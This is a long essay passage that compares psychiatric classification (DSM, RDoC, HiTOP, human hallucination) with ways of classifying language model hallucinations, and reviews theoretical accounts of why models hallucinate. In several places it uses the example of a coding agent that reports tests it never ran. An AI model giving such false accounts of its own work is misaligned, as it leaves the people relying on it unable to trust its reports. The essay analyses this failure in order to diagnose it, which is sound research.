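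Peter Zachar, who later co-wrote the paper on mechanistic clusters, argued in 2000 that psychiatric disorders are *practical kinds*. On this view, psychiatrists should judge a category by how well it serves a purpose, such as choosing a treatment, though the facts limit which categories will work. No natural boundary separates high blood pressure from normal pressure, for example, but doctors can choose a threshold that helps them prevent heart disease. Psychiatry at the Margins argues that the DSM's thresholds, by contrast, do not clearly optimize anything. Calling a category practical therefore does not justify it until someone has said what it is for and checked that it works.

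### How labels affect research and patients

John Stuart Mill remarked on the tendency to believe that whatever has a name must be a thing with an existence of its own. Hyman uses the word *reification* for this mistake and saw its effects as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001. Most researchers knew that the DSM's categories were provisional, but grant reviewers and journals almost always required them. Genetics teams often collected only enough information to make a DSM diagnosis, so they could not regroup their patients when they failed to find genes. (Hyman adds that the genetic methods of the time were also too weak.)

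The labels also affected treatment. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from problems with memory and thinking, which existing drugs barely improve. The DSM's criteria did not mention these problems, and the US Food and Drug Administration would not accept them as a target for new drugs until officials, academics and companies held a series of special meetings. An AI developer whose hallucination benchmark contained only short factual questions could similarly overlook an agent's false reports about its own work.

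The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term *looping effect* for cases where a label changes the people it describes and experts then revise the description. Patients learn what is expected of someone with their diagnosis and may come to behave or understand themselves differently. His main example was multiple personality. Early patients reported two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (Veldmeijer and van Os, 2026) makes a related point, calling DSM-based thinking a potential "identity intervention". Labels can also change language models, through training. If developers train a model to do well on a hallucination benchmark, they may remove the failures the benchmark covers and leave others, so earlier findings about "hallucination" may not fit the new model.

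The committee planning the next DSM accepts much of this criticism. In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026) report the objection that the manual's disorders are not natural kinds. They reply that clinicians need workable categories while researchers look for better boundaries. They found no alternative ready for adoption, and they are considering how to discourage people from treating the categories as real entities. Other researchers no longer start from the DSM's categories, notably those working on the Research Domain Criteria and HiTOP.

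The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026) proposes a four-part assessment covering the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and features such as anxiety that occur across many diagnoses. A clinician could diagnose just "psychosis" when information is limited, or schizophrenia when there is more. The committee also wants to publish the manual online, update it frequently, and rename it the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues that none of this will make the diagnoses valid. The committee set no strict timeline, and in October 2026 the manual in use was still DSM-5-TR, a 2022 revision of the fifth edition.

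### Hallucination in people

In medicine, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no external stimulus. The term is a useful example because it covers experiences with different causes. Evidence about the human brain does not apply to language models, however, because a model's false statement need not involve anything like perception.

| Setting | Typical experience | Leading explanations | Usual response |
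|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and other psychoses | Voices, which often comment or give orders | Several, including inner speech that the person does not recognize as their own | Drugs that block dopamine, and talking therapy |
| Eye disease (Charles Bonnet syndrome) | Silent patterns, faces or figures, which the person usually knows are unreal | Visual areas of the brain become active when they lack normal input from the eyes | Reassurance, and treatment of the eyes where possible |
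| Parkinson's disease | A sense that someone is nearby, or the sight of people or animals | Damage from the disease, together with effects of the drugs for it | Lower doses of those drugs, or a drug that acts on serotonin |
| Bereavement | The presence, sight or voice of the dead person | Grief and long-established expectations | Usually none |
| Falling asleep | Brief sights, sounds or sensations | Elements of dreaming that begin before sleep | Usually none |

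Hallucinations are common in people with no mental illness. For *The hallucinations of widowhood*, Rees (1971) interviewed 293 widowed people in Wales, and almost half had sensed, seen, heard or felt their dead spouse. When Ohayon and colleagues (1996) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in Britain, 37 per cent reported hallucinations while falling asleep.

Many of the drugs that quieten voices in schizophrenia make movement worse in people with Parkinson's disease, because they block dopamine, which those patients already lack. Hallucinations in the two diseases therefore look like different kinds under the intervention test, together with Craver's condition that the types should also arise in different circumstances.

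Even hearing voices may be more than one kind of experience. McCarthy-Jones and colleagues (2014) surveyed 199 psychiatric patients and proposed subtypes, including voices that constantly comment and command, voices that replay memories, and voices that resemble the person's own thoughts. Other researchers have proposed a type in which someone watching for threats mishears background noise as speech. Each proposal suggests a different therapy, but the subtypes are not well established, and one person may hear voices of several types.

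There is also evidence that some of these experiences share a mechanism. Perception combines sensory signals with expectations about what is there, and a person may hallucinate when expectations count for too much. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) repeatedly showed people a pattern while playing a faint tone, then showed the pattern alone. People who heard voices in daily life were more likely than others to report a tone that was not there, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. The finding therefore holds across diagnoses, and the mechanism distinguishes people who hear voices from those who do not. The study does not show that hallucinations in people with eye disease or Parkinson's arise in the same way.

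### Symptom, syndrome and disease

Doctors distinguish between symptoms, syndromes and diseases. A *symptom* is a single complaint, such as fever. A *syndrome* is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, whatever their cause. A *disease* is a condition whose cause or underlying process is known. Human hallucination is a symptom, one of five listed for schizophrenia. The psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn notes that a patient needs two or more of the five, so a person can have schizophrenia without hallucinating. Most DSM diagnoses are syndromes, and Jerome Wakefield, quoted in *Psychiatry’s New Validity Crisis*, describes them as having many different causes.

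A condition can move from one level to another. The DSM used to list Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, alongside autism. Oquendo and colleagues recount that it was taken out once researchers had found its genetic basis. The change made the classification more accurate, but they report that some US insurers then stopped paying to treat the syndrome's psychiatric symptoms.

"Hallucination" in a language model is most like a symptom, because people identify it from the output without knowing what produced it. Some cases, such as the outdated Olympics answer, are not symptoms, because a symptom is a change in the patient and these answers became wrong when the world changed.

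To establish a syndrome, researchers would have to find several features that regularly occur together. For instance, invented citations, false biographical details and descriptions of imaginary shops might all be most common on obscure subjects and change when the user asks again. Outdated facts would probably not belong, since a model may give the same outdated answer every time. To establish a disease, researchers would also have to identify the process that produces these features. The translation experiments by Raunak and colleagues came closest to this, because they produced hallucinations deliberately.

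A doctor whose patient reports seeing things that aren't there asks about eyesight, medication, sleep and recent bereavement before choosing a treatment. An engineer can investigate a false answer similarly, by checking whether the correct fact was in the context, whether it changed after the model's training cutoff, and whether the model gives the same answer when the question is rephrased.

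## Classifying by underlying function instead of symptom

Some psychiatric researchers no longer begin with diagnoses, because patients with the same diagnosis can have few symptoms in common. The US National Institute of Mental Health launched the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009 to study mental disorders through underlying functions, such as memory and the response to threat. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which 40 psychologists and psychiatrists began in 2015, still uses symptoms but groups them by how often they occur together. Engineers could study language model failures by underlying function or by how often they occur together.

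### How RDoC works

A study based on the DSM usually takes people with one diagnosis and looks for something that has gone wrong in all of them. NIMH's *About RDoC* describes an approach in which researchers start instead with a function that everyone has, then ask which departures from its normal range could explain a symptom, whatever the patient's diagnosis.

The rows of the RDoC matrix are functions, grouped into six *domains*: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, arousal and its regulation, and movement. Each domain contains narrower functions called *constructs*, such as attention and working memory within cognition. According to *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, researchers define a construct using data on both a psychological function and the brain circuit that carries it out.

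The columns are *units of analysis*, meaning kinds of evidence. They cover genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report, and another column lists experimental tasks. The row for fear, for example, includes parts of the amygdala under circuits, heart rate under physiology, freezing under behaviour, and a questionnaire under self-report.

RDoC also changes who takes part in a study. Researchers interested in attention might recruit people who have trouble concentrating, whether they have depression, schizophrenia or no diagnosis. NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* advises them to consider including people whose symptoms are too mild for a diagnosis, because a construct covers the whole range from normal to abnormal. Researchers may still use DSM diagnoses to select participants, and NIMH does not intend RDoC for diagnosing patients.

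### How HiTOP groups symptoms

HiTOP relies on factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations between many measurements by a few unobserved quantities called factors. In the simplest case, a person's score $x_i$ on symptom *i* depends on one factor *f* and on an error term $e_i$ that is unique to the symptom:

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

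The number $\lambda_i$, called a loading, measures how closely the symptom follows the factor. (The second formula assumes that all scores are on a standard scale.) If two symptoms have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation should be 0.56. Researchers look for the factors and loadings that best fit the observed correlations.

Repeating this at successive levels produces a hierarchy. Fears of eating, reading or working in front of others make up performance anxiety, which is part of social anxiety. Social anxiety and phobias belong to a broader factor called fear, and fear and distress belong to the *internalizing* spectrum, one of six spectra in HiTOP. A patient who meets the DSM's criteria for both depression and generalized anxiety disorder would simply have a high internalizing score.

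The factors summarize correlations without identifying causes, so they cannot settle the dispute with network theory. The same symptom can also develop in different ways in different people. *Beyond DSM Categories* therefore distinguishes a dimension that describes or predicts symptoms well from one that corresponds to a disease process.

### What the two frameworks have delivered

RDoC has shaped a large body of research but has so far had little effect on treatment. Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues reported in *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (2026) that no approved treatment had been explicitly developed on RDoC principles.

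Their main example is aticaprant, a drug for anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things. Brain scans first confirmed that tolerable doses blocked nearly all of the drug's target receptors. An eight-week trial then tested it in people with anhedonia who had various mood and anxiety disorders. Compared with a placebo, aticaprant increased activity in a reward region of the brain while participants played for money, and it improved their scores on a pleasure questionnaire. A second trial, in people with depression, also had encouraging results. But in March 2025, Johnson & Johnson stopped a larger trial testing it as an add-on treatment for depression because it did not appear to work well enough.

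This is weak evidence against RDoC, since the later trials went back to selecting patients by diagnosis. Magaraggia and colleagues partly blame regulators, who still approve drugs for diagnoses, and the lack of validated measures for functions like enjoyment. It is also possible that aticaprant does not help enough.

Critics have long accused RDoC of a bias towards biology. In 2013 NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, listed among its assumptions that mental disorders are biological disorders involving brain circuits. Five of the matrix's eight columns are biological, yet in the January 2022 version the genes column was empty even for fear and working memory. *RDoC more than a decade later* reports that the designers chose "units of analysis" over "levels of analysis" to avoid implying that everything reduces to biology. NIMH also encourages research on environment and development. These points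 only partly answer the critics, because a construct still needs a brain circuit and the matrix has no column for a patient's circumstances.

A more serious problem is that the constructs themselves may be wrong. In 2025, Quah, Jo and colleagues, in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, tested RDoC's domains on 84 maps of brain activity from studies with 6,192 participants. Each map showed which regions became more active during a task. Some of their models added a general factor *G*, common to all tasks, to a specific factor *F* that only some tasks share:

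$$x_i = \lambda_i G + \gamma_i F_{k(i)} + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a map and $F_{k(i)}$ is the specific factor it belongs to. The specific factors were RDoC's domains in one set of models and eight factors the researchers derived from the data in the other.

RDoC did reasonably well, with 32 of the 37 maps used to build the models clearly associated with their assigned domain. But the data-driven factors fitted better, including on maps held back for testing and on 36 others from a separate database, which is stronger evidence than a better fit on the maps they were derived from. Maps of cognitive tasks were spread over several factors, which suggests that RDoC's cognitive domain combines things the brain does differently. Quah, Madsen and colleagues (2025), in *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, describe the domain structure as still largely unvalidated against brain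 images from individuals.

NIMH answers that the matrix is a set of examples for researchers to revise, and it has already added the domain for movement. That is a fair reply to the finding about cognition, but it makes the framework as a whole hard to refute. Magaraggia and colleagues add that NIMH has no firm criteria for what counts as an RDoC study, so researchers could call an ordinary trial an RDoC study.

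The case that HiTOP has improved measurement is stronger. Scores on its dimensions are more reliable than yes-or-no diagnoses, and every patient has a score, so clinicians don't need a leftover category for people who fit no diagnosis. But its samples include too few people over 60 and too many from Western countries, and critics consider its choice of statistical method partly arbitrary. The consortium considers the current structure provisional and has a working group to revise it.

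Neither framework has replaced the DSM in the clinic. In 2026, NIMH's *RDoC Funding Opportunities* listed no open calls dedicated to RDoC, though researchers could still propose their own projects. The planned redesign of the DSM draws on both approaches. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) lists genetic risk scores and subtypes of depression involving inflammation among the candidates for its biological part.

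### A matrix for language models

A similar matrix for factual errors in language models could have five functions as rows and four kinds of evidence as columns. One tool needed to fill it in is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict a property of the model's output.

| Function | Training data | Internal features | Output behaviour | Self-report |
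|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a fact | How often the text states the fact, and how often it states a rival claim | Whether a probe can recover the fact | Whether the model gives the fact under any wording | Whether the model claims to have heard of the subject |
| Retrieving it | How many different wordings of the fact occur | Whether the same activity appears for different wordings | Whether the answers to rephrased questions agree | Which answer the model prefers when shown several of its own |
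| Judging whether one knows it | Whether post-training examples of "I don't know" match real gaps in the model's knowledge | Whether a probe can separate known from unknown subjects | Whether answers that stay the same when repeated are more often right | The model's stated chance of being right |
| Weighing context against memory | How often documents in the training examples contradict common belief | Whether blocking information from the context changes the answer | Whether the answer changes when someone edits the document | Which passage the model cites as its source |
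| Deciding to answer | Whether raters preferred a guess to an abstention | Whether altering the activations turns an answer into an abstention | How often the model abstains on unanswerable questions | Whether the model describes its answer as a guess |

Researchers should make the same measurements on correct answers, which correspond to the normal cases in RDoC. The next table lists the function most likely to be at fault in each of the eight example failures, with a test that could show that this assignment is wrong.

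| Failure | Likely fault | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Judging whether one knows | Ask in a new conversation whether the paper exists. If the model denies it, the fault was in deciding to answer. |
| Wrong answer that a rephrasing corrects | Retrieving | Try many wordings. If correct answers are no more common than lucky guesses, the model never stored the fact. |
| Popular misconception | Storing | Ask what neuroscientists think of the claim. If the model rejects it, the model has stored the truth as well and failed to retrieve it. |
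| Outdated fact | Storing | Supply today's date. If the model then warns that its answer may be out of date, it can judge the limits of its knowledge but did not do so unprompted. |
| Summary that contradicts its source | Weighing context against memory | Change the date in the article. If the summary still gives 2021, the year probably comes from memory. If it gives a different wrong year, the model is misreading the article. |
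| Acceptance of a false premise | Judging whether one knows | Ask neutrally whether the shop exists. If the model has no record of it, the user's wording outweighed what the model knew. |
| Arithmetic slip | None of the five | Try larger numbers. If errors become more frequent, the matrix needs a row for calculation. |
| Report of a test never run | Weighing context against memory | Ask which tests the log records. If the agent answers "none", it can read the log, and the fault arose in writing the report. |

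This first sorting groups the invented citation with the imaginary bookstore, the misconception with the outdated Olympics answer, and the vaccine summary with the unrun test. The Murakami answer is on its own, and the arithmetic slip is outside the matrix. Under the common division into factuality and faithfulness, five of the eight (the citation, the bookstore, the misconception, the Olympics answer and the Murakami answer) would count as factuality hallucinations, but here they fall under three functions. The misconception and the Olympics answer are also the two that Bang and colleagues' definition excludes.

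Deciding to answer plays the same part in all eight failures as it does in every correct answer, so it is too general to be the shared mechanism that a natural kind would need.

These assignments are hypotheses, and the rows could be as badly drawn as RDoC's cognitive domain. Researchers could test them with HiTOP's method, by giving many models a large set of questions for each type of failure and seeing which error rates rise and fall together. More capable models probably make fewer errors of every type, so all the rates would be correlated even if the failures had nothing else in common. The equation that Quah and colleagues used can separate that general factor from the specific ones. If the matrix is right, models that often invent citations should also describe imaginary shops more often than their general ability would predict. The study would need models from many developers, because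 closely related models aren't independent evidence.

### Diagnostic manuals for AI

Several authors have proposed manuals of disorders for AI systems. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) called for catalogues modelled on the DSM-5, with conditions such as addiction in systems that learn from rewards. They required the disorders to be verified experimentally, but they proposed a research agenda and did not test any categories themselves. Nell Watson and Ali Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) named 32 dysfunctions. One of them, "synthetic confabulation", covers plausible but invented facts and sources alike, so it groups failures by how they look, much as "hallucination" does.

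*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) outlines a discipline that runs from model "anatomy" to treatment. It classifies hallucination as an observable sign and separates such signs from the conditions that might cause them. Jeong acknowledges that three of the five proposed layers of diagnosis are only concepts and that the account of treatment is entirely theoretical.

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a companion paper, introduces a standard form for case reports and sorts 20 cases into five categories meant to reflect mechanisms. It gives hallucination as one reason not to classify by symptom. One model may hallucinate because its training data contain errors, and another because its instructions press it to answer even when it is unsure. In the matrix above, the first would be a fault in storing and the second a fault in deciding to answer. However, none of the 20 cases compares two such models.

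Psychiatrists would ask whether these categories have validators, such as a distinctive course or response to treatment. Jeong grades the evidence for each case on four levels. Eight cases are at the lowest level, eleven have partial controls, one is a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. The eight weakest cases all concern one agent, Hazel_OC, and rely heavily on its own reports. Two of its conditions, "Context Anosognosia" and "Calibration Decay", are in different categories but look like the same observation. Both involve staying confident while losing track of the facts, and the evidence for each includes the same figure, a half-life of 4.7 conversational turns.

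There is some evidence about treatment. Over 30 days, Hazel_OC received 76 ambiguous instructions and asked no clarifying questions. Jeong diagnoses this as "Clarification Aversion Syndrome". After someone added a rule about when to ask, no work had to be redone during a ten-day trial. But such a rule would probably help whatever the cause.

The controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated about 95 per cent of the time with no special instructions, and about 20 per cent when told to play competitively. The difference shows that the instructions changed the behaviour, but not that following them is a disorder. The experiment also has no direct bearing on false statements.

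### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Researchers can compare a language model with an exact copy that differs in one respect, which doctors can't do with a patient. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes experimental methods for using machines to learn about people, but these methods also suit the study of hallucination. For example, an engineer could restore the coding agent to the moment before it reported its tests, then run it hundreds of times with the log and hundreds without it. Many runs are necessary because the model chooses tokens partly at random.

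Starting a new conversation clears the context but doesn't change the model's weights. The imaginary bookstore should therefore disappear if nobody mentions it again, while the misconception about the brain is likely to return whenever someone asks about it. Schulz and Scheuber call the first kind of state *in-context* and the second *lasting*. A correction typed into the conversation could fix an in-context state, but a lasting one would remain for the next user.

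Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the value of this with an experiment on rats. Animals given shocks they cannot escape will later fail to escape shocks that they could. For decades, most psychologists thought these animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. A rival theory was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that having control teaches an animal to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour. Amat and colleagues then switched off a region at the front of the brain in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the rival theory predicted. An invented citation similarly looks the same whether the model failed to detect that it lacked the information or detected this and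 answered anyway. Altering one of those processes inside the model could show which had failed.

Developers can train a new copy of a model without the web pages that repeat a misconception. This would directly test the storing explanation, though it would be expensive for a large model.

Self-report is less trustworthy in models than in patients, because a model has read many descriptions of how people talk about themselves. In one experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading accounts of traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's answers may therefore have been a continuation of familiar writing. Schulz and Scheuber's audit covered 43 studies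 that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states, and none of the studies on text-trained models included a test that ruled this out. A model's remark that it is "only guessing" needs the same caution until researchers have compared it with the model's accuracy or internal activity.

It is also unclear what counts as normal function in a model. RDoC can use healthy people as a reference, but a model that repeats a popular misconception may be predicting likely text, which is just what pretraining rewarded. The error is then a malfunction only relative to what developers and users want.

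Finally, all copies of a model have the same weights, so testing a thousand of them is like examining one patient a thousand times, and the results may not apply to any other model. Long follow-up studies of the kind Robins and Guze wanted are also harder, because a developer may retrain or replace a model within months.

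## The argument that all hallucinations have one cause

Sorting hallucinations by function is worthwhile only if they have different causes, and several researchers argue that they all have the same cause. Some propose a single definition that covers every case. Others trace hallucination to a statistical pressure in training, or point out that a model produces true and false answers by the same process.

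### One definition

Liu and colleagues, who asked what it means to reduce hallucinations by 40 per cent, have worked out a single definition in detail. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who calls an output a hallucination is comparing it with some standard of truth, such as a source document, the real world or the current state of a web page.
2. Three choices specify any such standard: what is true, what the model can observe, and which source prevails when sources conflict.
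3. An output is a hallucination if it makes a claim that is false by the chosen standard.
4. All hallucinations are therefore the same failure, an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output.

In the formal version, a *reference world model* $W = (S, H, R)$ fixes what is true. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction (such as instructions and logs), and rules for which combinations can occur. A *view function* $V(W, x)$ selects the part of that world that is available for an input *x*, and a *conflict policy* *P* settles disagreements between sources. A truth function *T* then labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output *y*, the definition is:

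$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false for at least one } c \in C(y)$$

The Sherlock Holmes example, in which the model's reply conflicts with the passage about 221B Baker Street, shows how much depends on the policy.

| | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Outside knowledge overrides the passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Holmes is fictional" | Unknown | True |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
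| The whole reply | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

The model and its computation are the same in both columns, so examining the model alone could not settle the matter, as with the outdated Olympics answer.

Stating *W*, *V* and *P* would settle many disputes about what a benchmark measures, but the new definition doesn't automatically give the same results as older ones. Maynez and colleagues counted the year 2016 as a hallucination because the source article never gave it. Under the new definition, that claim is unknown rather than false, unless the evaluator treats the article as a complete account of events.

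The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. The formula depends only on the output, while "an inaccurate model of the world" describes something inside the system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent the world very well and still hallucinate by claiming too much on partial information. They also want to exclude incentive errors, in which a model has some internal sign of uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence. The formula can't exclude these, because the output contains the same false claim whatever caused it.

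Liu, Gangal and colleagues' own benchmark suggests that the definition covers several failures. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies it to three settings where software can check every claim: small simulated rooms, chess positions, and records of work on a Linux computer. In chess, two models had opposite weaknesses, even though both could reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 48 per cent of questions about the result of a hypothetical move, but only 2 per cent of those that required following a long game without seeing the board. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong on 13 per cent of the first type and 75 per cent of the second.

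Longer reasoning also reduced some kinds of error and increased others. In the simulated rooms, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7 to 1.7 per cent on questions about what was in view, but raised it from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent on questions about the consequences of actions. With the Linux records, though, longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every type of question. Liu, Gangal and colleagues conclude that different hallucinations probably arise from "qualitatively distinct failure modes". But many researchers would call a wrong prediction about a chess move faulty reasoning rather than hallucination, so some of this variety may come from the paper's broad definition of hallucination.

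### One statistical cause

The most influential argument for a common cause comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They published a revised account in *Nature* the following April, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their argument has six steps:

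1. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text.
2. Anyone can use such a model to classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether it gives them a high or a low probability.
3. If the model classifies badly, it must also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate or more.
4. Some facts follow no pattern, so the training text gives no way to classify statements about them.
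5. Pretraining therefore produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.
6. Post-training could remove many of these errors, but developers judge models by tests that reward guessing, so the errors persist.

The third step is the main theorem. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The classification test mixes equal shares of real text and random errors, and a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then:

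$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate on the classification test. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little total probability could fit the text better by rescaling their probabilities. A model with a small $\delta$ is *calibrated* in a weak sense.

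The factor of two arises because real text is only half of the test. Suppose the true statements that fall below the threshold make up a share *m* of the training text. They then add *m*/2 to the classification error. Because the model is calibrated, about *m* of what it generates also falls below the threshold. True statements can make up very little of that, at most $|V|/|E|$, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of *m* must therefore be errors, so the rate of generated errors from this source is about *m*, twice the *m*/2 added to the classification error. The correction $|V|/|E|$ is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

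Birthdays also illustrate the fourth step. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A model can learn to spell a word that is rare in its training data, because spelling has patterns, but nothing else about a person reveals their birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already worked out how often to expect such errors in a simpler case, using an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds someone sees on an island belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent.

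The same reasoning applies to training data. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the data concern a birthday mentioned nowhere else, then about 20 per cent of birthday statements in the wider body of text concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to birthdays it has never seen, and almost all the dates it produces for them are wrong. The errors come from these missing birthdays. The single mentions help to estimate how many are missing, but the theorem doesn't require the model to forget the birthdays it saw once.

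The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *N* is the number of examples, and each question has at least *K* wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With *s* = 0.2, *K* = 364, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, so the model must give a wrong date at least 18 per cent of the time. With more examples, this minimum approaches 20 per cent. A calibrated model can come close to the minimum. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between single mentions, calibration and hallucination.

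Kalai and Vempala used a different definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on their work, points out that in their framework any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents counts as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes would not count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids the conflict by assuming that all the training text is true.

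### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess can gain a point and cannot lose one. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, a model that is correct with probability *p* can expect this score from answering:

$$p - (1-p)L$$

The result is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of three points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

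| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% likely to be right | Expected score, 80% likely to be right | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 point | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 points | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues show how this can discourage an effective remedy. They asked models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. In one condition, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, but also its correct answers from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. With a penalty of one point for each error, the average score per question would rise from 0.43 to 0.52.

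They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. The four models they tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of three or nine points and no check for agreement, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Announcing a penalty helps only when a model has some indication that it may be wrong.

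### Several causes within the theory

Kalai and colleagues do not claim that rare facts explain every hallucination. They list other reasons why a classifier, and so a model, makes errors:

- **The model may be poor at the task.** DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three *D*s in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.
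- **The training data may contain errors.** A model can repeat a conspiracy theory or a popular misconception.
- **The question may be unlike the training data.** Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a model may follow the more familiar comparison.
- **The problem may be too hard to compute.** No practical amount of computation will decrypt a well-encrypted message.

Even invented citations, perhaps the best-known hallucinations, don't fit the explanation that models get facts wrong because those facts are rare in the training data. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 version that most publications appear in many places, such as personal web pages, CVs and other papers' references, so few should appear only once in the data. They suggest that the fault is in how the model represents publications, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.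 If so, invented citations have more in common with the miscounted letters than with the wrong birthdays.

The theorem is broader than hallucination, because *E* can be any set of errors. The 2026 version applies it to an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. Kalai and colleagues call this a hallucination rate, though most people would call it a grammatical mistake. The theorem therefore fails the fourth test for a natural kind, that its members should be separable from other failures. The more specific causes do better, because they predict which errors a model will make.

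The bound also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, though, because it would not reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for *base models*, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI's own summary, *why language models hallucinate*, also argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

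### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers have tried to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and a computable function *f* that gives the correct answer to every question. Under this definition, a model also hallucinates if it abstains when *f* gives an answer.

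The proof uses a diagonal argument. We can list all the models as $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ and all the questions as $q_1, q_2, q_3, \ldots$, and then choose *f* so that its answer to $q_1$ differs from that of $M_1$, its answer to $q_2$ differs from those of $M_1$ and $M_2$, and so on down the list. Every model's answers then differ from those of *f* on infinitely many questions. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the result covers all current models at every stage of training and implies that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations.

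However, the proof constructs *f* specifically so that every model on the list fails. It would work equally well for a list of calculators or databases, and it doesn't explain why a model would describe an imaginary bookstore but know the capital of France. It also sets no minimum on how often errors occur, since the infinitely many questions a model gets wrong could together make up one in a billion of those that people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this last point in its title.

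Other proofs start from different limits. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) derives its theorem from how a model arrives at an answer, and contrasts this approach with work based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's undecidable problems. The proofs define hallucination differently and give different reasons why it can't be eliminated, so their shared conclusion is not evidence of a common mechanism.

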